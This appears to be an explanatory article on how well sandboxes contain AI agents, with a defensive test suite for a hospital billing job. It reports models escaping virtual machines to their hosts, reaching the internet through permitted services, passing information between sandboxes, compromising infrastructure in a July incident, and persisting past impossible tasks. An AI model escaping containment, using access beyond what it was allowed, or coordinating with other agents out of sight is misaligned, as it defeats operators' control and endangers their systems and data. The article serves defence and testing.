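To test the new design, OpenAI had two of its strongest models attack it. The models received the source code, configuration files and documentation. Their goals were to reach the real internet, break through internal security boundaries, and contact agents in other sandboxes. The exercise used several hundred billion tokens and cost tens of millions of yuan.

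The models succeeded at all three. They escaped a virtual machine and ran code on its host. They found ways to get limited internet access through nearly all the services that had to stay connected, such as logging and authentication. They could also exchange information between sandboxes through shared resources. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that training then resumed with stronger defences. The exercise revealed flaws that OpenAI could fix before another agent found them. It also showed that a design with several layers can start with weaknesses in every layer.

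OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would be modeled on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks that is used in industries such as aviation. OpenAI describes safety cases of that quality as a goal it has not yet reached.

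Anthropic's repair to Cowork, the session-token proxy, was narrower and kept the agent online.

### Testing a sandbox without attacking it

Most operators couldn't afford an exercise like OpenAI's, but they still need to know whether their own sandboxes work. *The AI escape is a red herring* (Whiteley, 2026) argues that being unable to tell good sandboxes from bad ones is a bigger problem than the escape itself.

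Operators can learn much from harmless tests. A test script tries an action that the policy forbids, such as opening a dummy file, and records whether the system blocks it. The script needs no exploit, because it only checks whether the system enforces the limits the operator expects.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin and colleagues, 2025) was an early test suite for systems that run and assess code written by language models. Its hand-written test cases cover access to sensitive information, changes to the file system, communication with outside systems, and other dangerous operations. Rabin and colleagues ran it on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI models. The results accurately described the limits on a model instructed to write malicious code and showed developers where to tighten the platform. The study predates the models of 2026, so it doesn't show that an environment that does well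 on the tests would contain one of them.

The hospital could write a small test suite for the version of its billing job that runs in a virtual machine and can reach only the database and the package mirror.

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Open this month's spreadsheet | Works | The sandbox is too strict, or the test is broken |
| Open a dummy patient export stored on the host | No such file | Somebody shared too large a folder |
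| Write a file to the read-only input folder | Refused | The folder is writable |
| Look for a harmless test process running on the host | Not visible | The script is running outside the virtual machine |
| Look for a dummy secret from the harness's environment | Not present | The harness passes on all its variables |
| Fetch a known package from the mirror | Works | The firewall blocks a service the job needs |
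| Connect to an outside test server that the hospital owns | Refused | A direct route to the internet is open |
| Look up the test server's name | Refused | The sandbox can use a public DNS server |
| Connect to a test service on the internal network | Refused | The rules cover only outside addresses |

The tests that should succeed are as important as the tests that should fail. If the network cable is loose, every forbidden connection fails and the sandbox appears to work perfectly. For the same reason, the hospital should first confirm from outside the sandbox that the dummy file exists and that the test server answers. It should also check the server's log, because a program can report an error even when its request reached the server.

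The checks have to run through the same harness and under the same account as the agent's code. If an administrator runs them from an ordinary terminal, they test the administrator's permissions. Each check should run once directly in Python and once in a program that the Python script starts, since some limits cover only the first process. If the design uses a proxy, another test should confirm that a connection to a permitted site fails when the proxy is off.

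OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from human error or from several changes that seem unrelated. The hospital should repeat the suite after every change to the sandbox, firewall, harness or operating system, and also on a schedule to catch unreported changes. A failed check should stop the next billing run until staff have found the cause. OpenAI is adding automated probes to its research environment for a similar purpose.

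### What a passed test leaves open

OpenAI's package mirror would probably have passed a suite like this before July. The containers could not connect to the internet directly, the mirror supplied packages as intended, and nobody knew about the flaw, which was in a permitted service. Checking the kernel's version against published flaws could have caught the later problem, and a DNS test might have found the September gap if it had covered the right kind of lookup.

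Repeating the same check does not help find unknown flaws. A rule that blocks a connection today will block an identical one tomorrow unless something has changed, so a thousand successful checks provide little more evidence than one.

Varied attacks by a capable model give more information, though still not proof. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that *n* attempts all fail. The highest value of *p* that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

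(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could therefore still be about 1%, or 100 escapes in 10,000 attempts. Even this bound assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. It says nothing about a stronger model, or about agents that pass discoveries to one another as OpenAI's did.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

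These incidents do not show how often sandboxes fail. The companies have described runs in which something went wrong, but have not said how many comparable runs stayed within their limits. The AI Security Institute does give the number of runs, reporting 19 actions in ten runs, but those agents had a hacking task and open internet access.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic found its three cases in a review of old evaluations, and OpenAI identified earlier misbehaviour only after going back through its records. Companies that have reported no incidents may have had none, or may not have searched.

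Ordinary deployments differ from these evaluations. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, and the agents in the July tests lacked the instructions and reviewers that accompany its products. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with a product's harness and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Its Auto-review model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and a company that builds its own harness may not have the same protection.

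ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. Agents also took part in the messaging more when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

Everyday agents rarely work on hacking puzzles, but they do run into impossible tasks. If the hospital's database password has expired, the agent cannot finish the comparison, and a persistent model might look for another way to get the records. The harness should let the agent report that it is stuck and end the run after a fixed number of failures. These measures would take little effort and would remove some of the pressure that preceded the July incident.

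### Whether sandboxing is enough for highly capable models

In August, the security company Trail of Bits gave the model GPT 5.6-Cyber the task of escaping a virtual machine. The company is among the most pessimistic of those who have tested this kind of containment. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes its conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough" because it offers too much to attack. Even a simulated display adds code that might contain a flaw. Schneier himself says of the approach that "it won't work".

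iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* makes a similar argument about containers, and adds that user namespaces, a common remedy for kernel flaws, may make matters worse. The surprising part of the July incident, in this view, was how well agents already combined several vulnerabilities into one route. A flaw that looks minor when a defender assesses it alone may supply the missing step.

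Escapes from off-the-shelf virtual machines may be weaker evidence about designs such as Firecracker, which has far fewer simulated devices to attack. But OpenAI's models also escaped virtual machines that the company had hardened. The models had the source code and an enormous budget, which most attackers lack, though much sandbox software is open source and the cost of a given amount of model use tends to fall.

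In response, OpenAI assumes that any single control can fail and surrounds it with others. It now tries to ensure that one compromised workload or service cannot by itself open a route to the internet. But an agent that can keep trying may get through the layers one at a time, as happened in July, so someone has to detect the first breach before the agent reaches the last layer.

For that reason OpenAI combines security controls such as containment with monitoring and with alignment, the training that makes harmful actions less likely. It also argues that checking actions one at a time is inadequate for models that work for days, because each step may look acceptable while the whole sequence does not. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts containment first during research and gives more weight to monitoring and protection against misuse once people use the model.

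A sandbox is still useful against most harmful code, which doesn't include a new way to break a hypervisor. The virtual machine that Trail of Bits' agent escaped would still stop a script that deletes the wrong folder, or a malicious package that looks for passwords in the user's home directory. But how much protection a sandbox gives depends on what the agent can do if it turns hostile, and that is changing. OpenAI said in August that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. An operator who moves to a more capable model should reconsider the sandbox, even if the job is otherwise the same.

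Unlike OpenAI, the hospital could run its monthly job on a separate computer with no network connection, because the job needs no live web pages or outside monitoring service. Staff would carry the input files in and take out only a small report in a fixed format. An agent that broke out of the virtual machine would then find no patient exports on the computer and no route to any other machine. Staff would lose the convenience of running the job from the analyst's desk.
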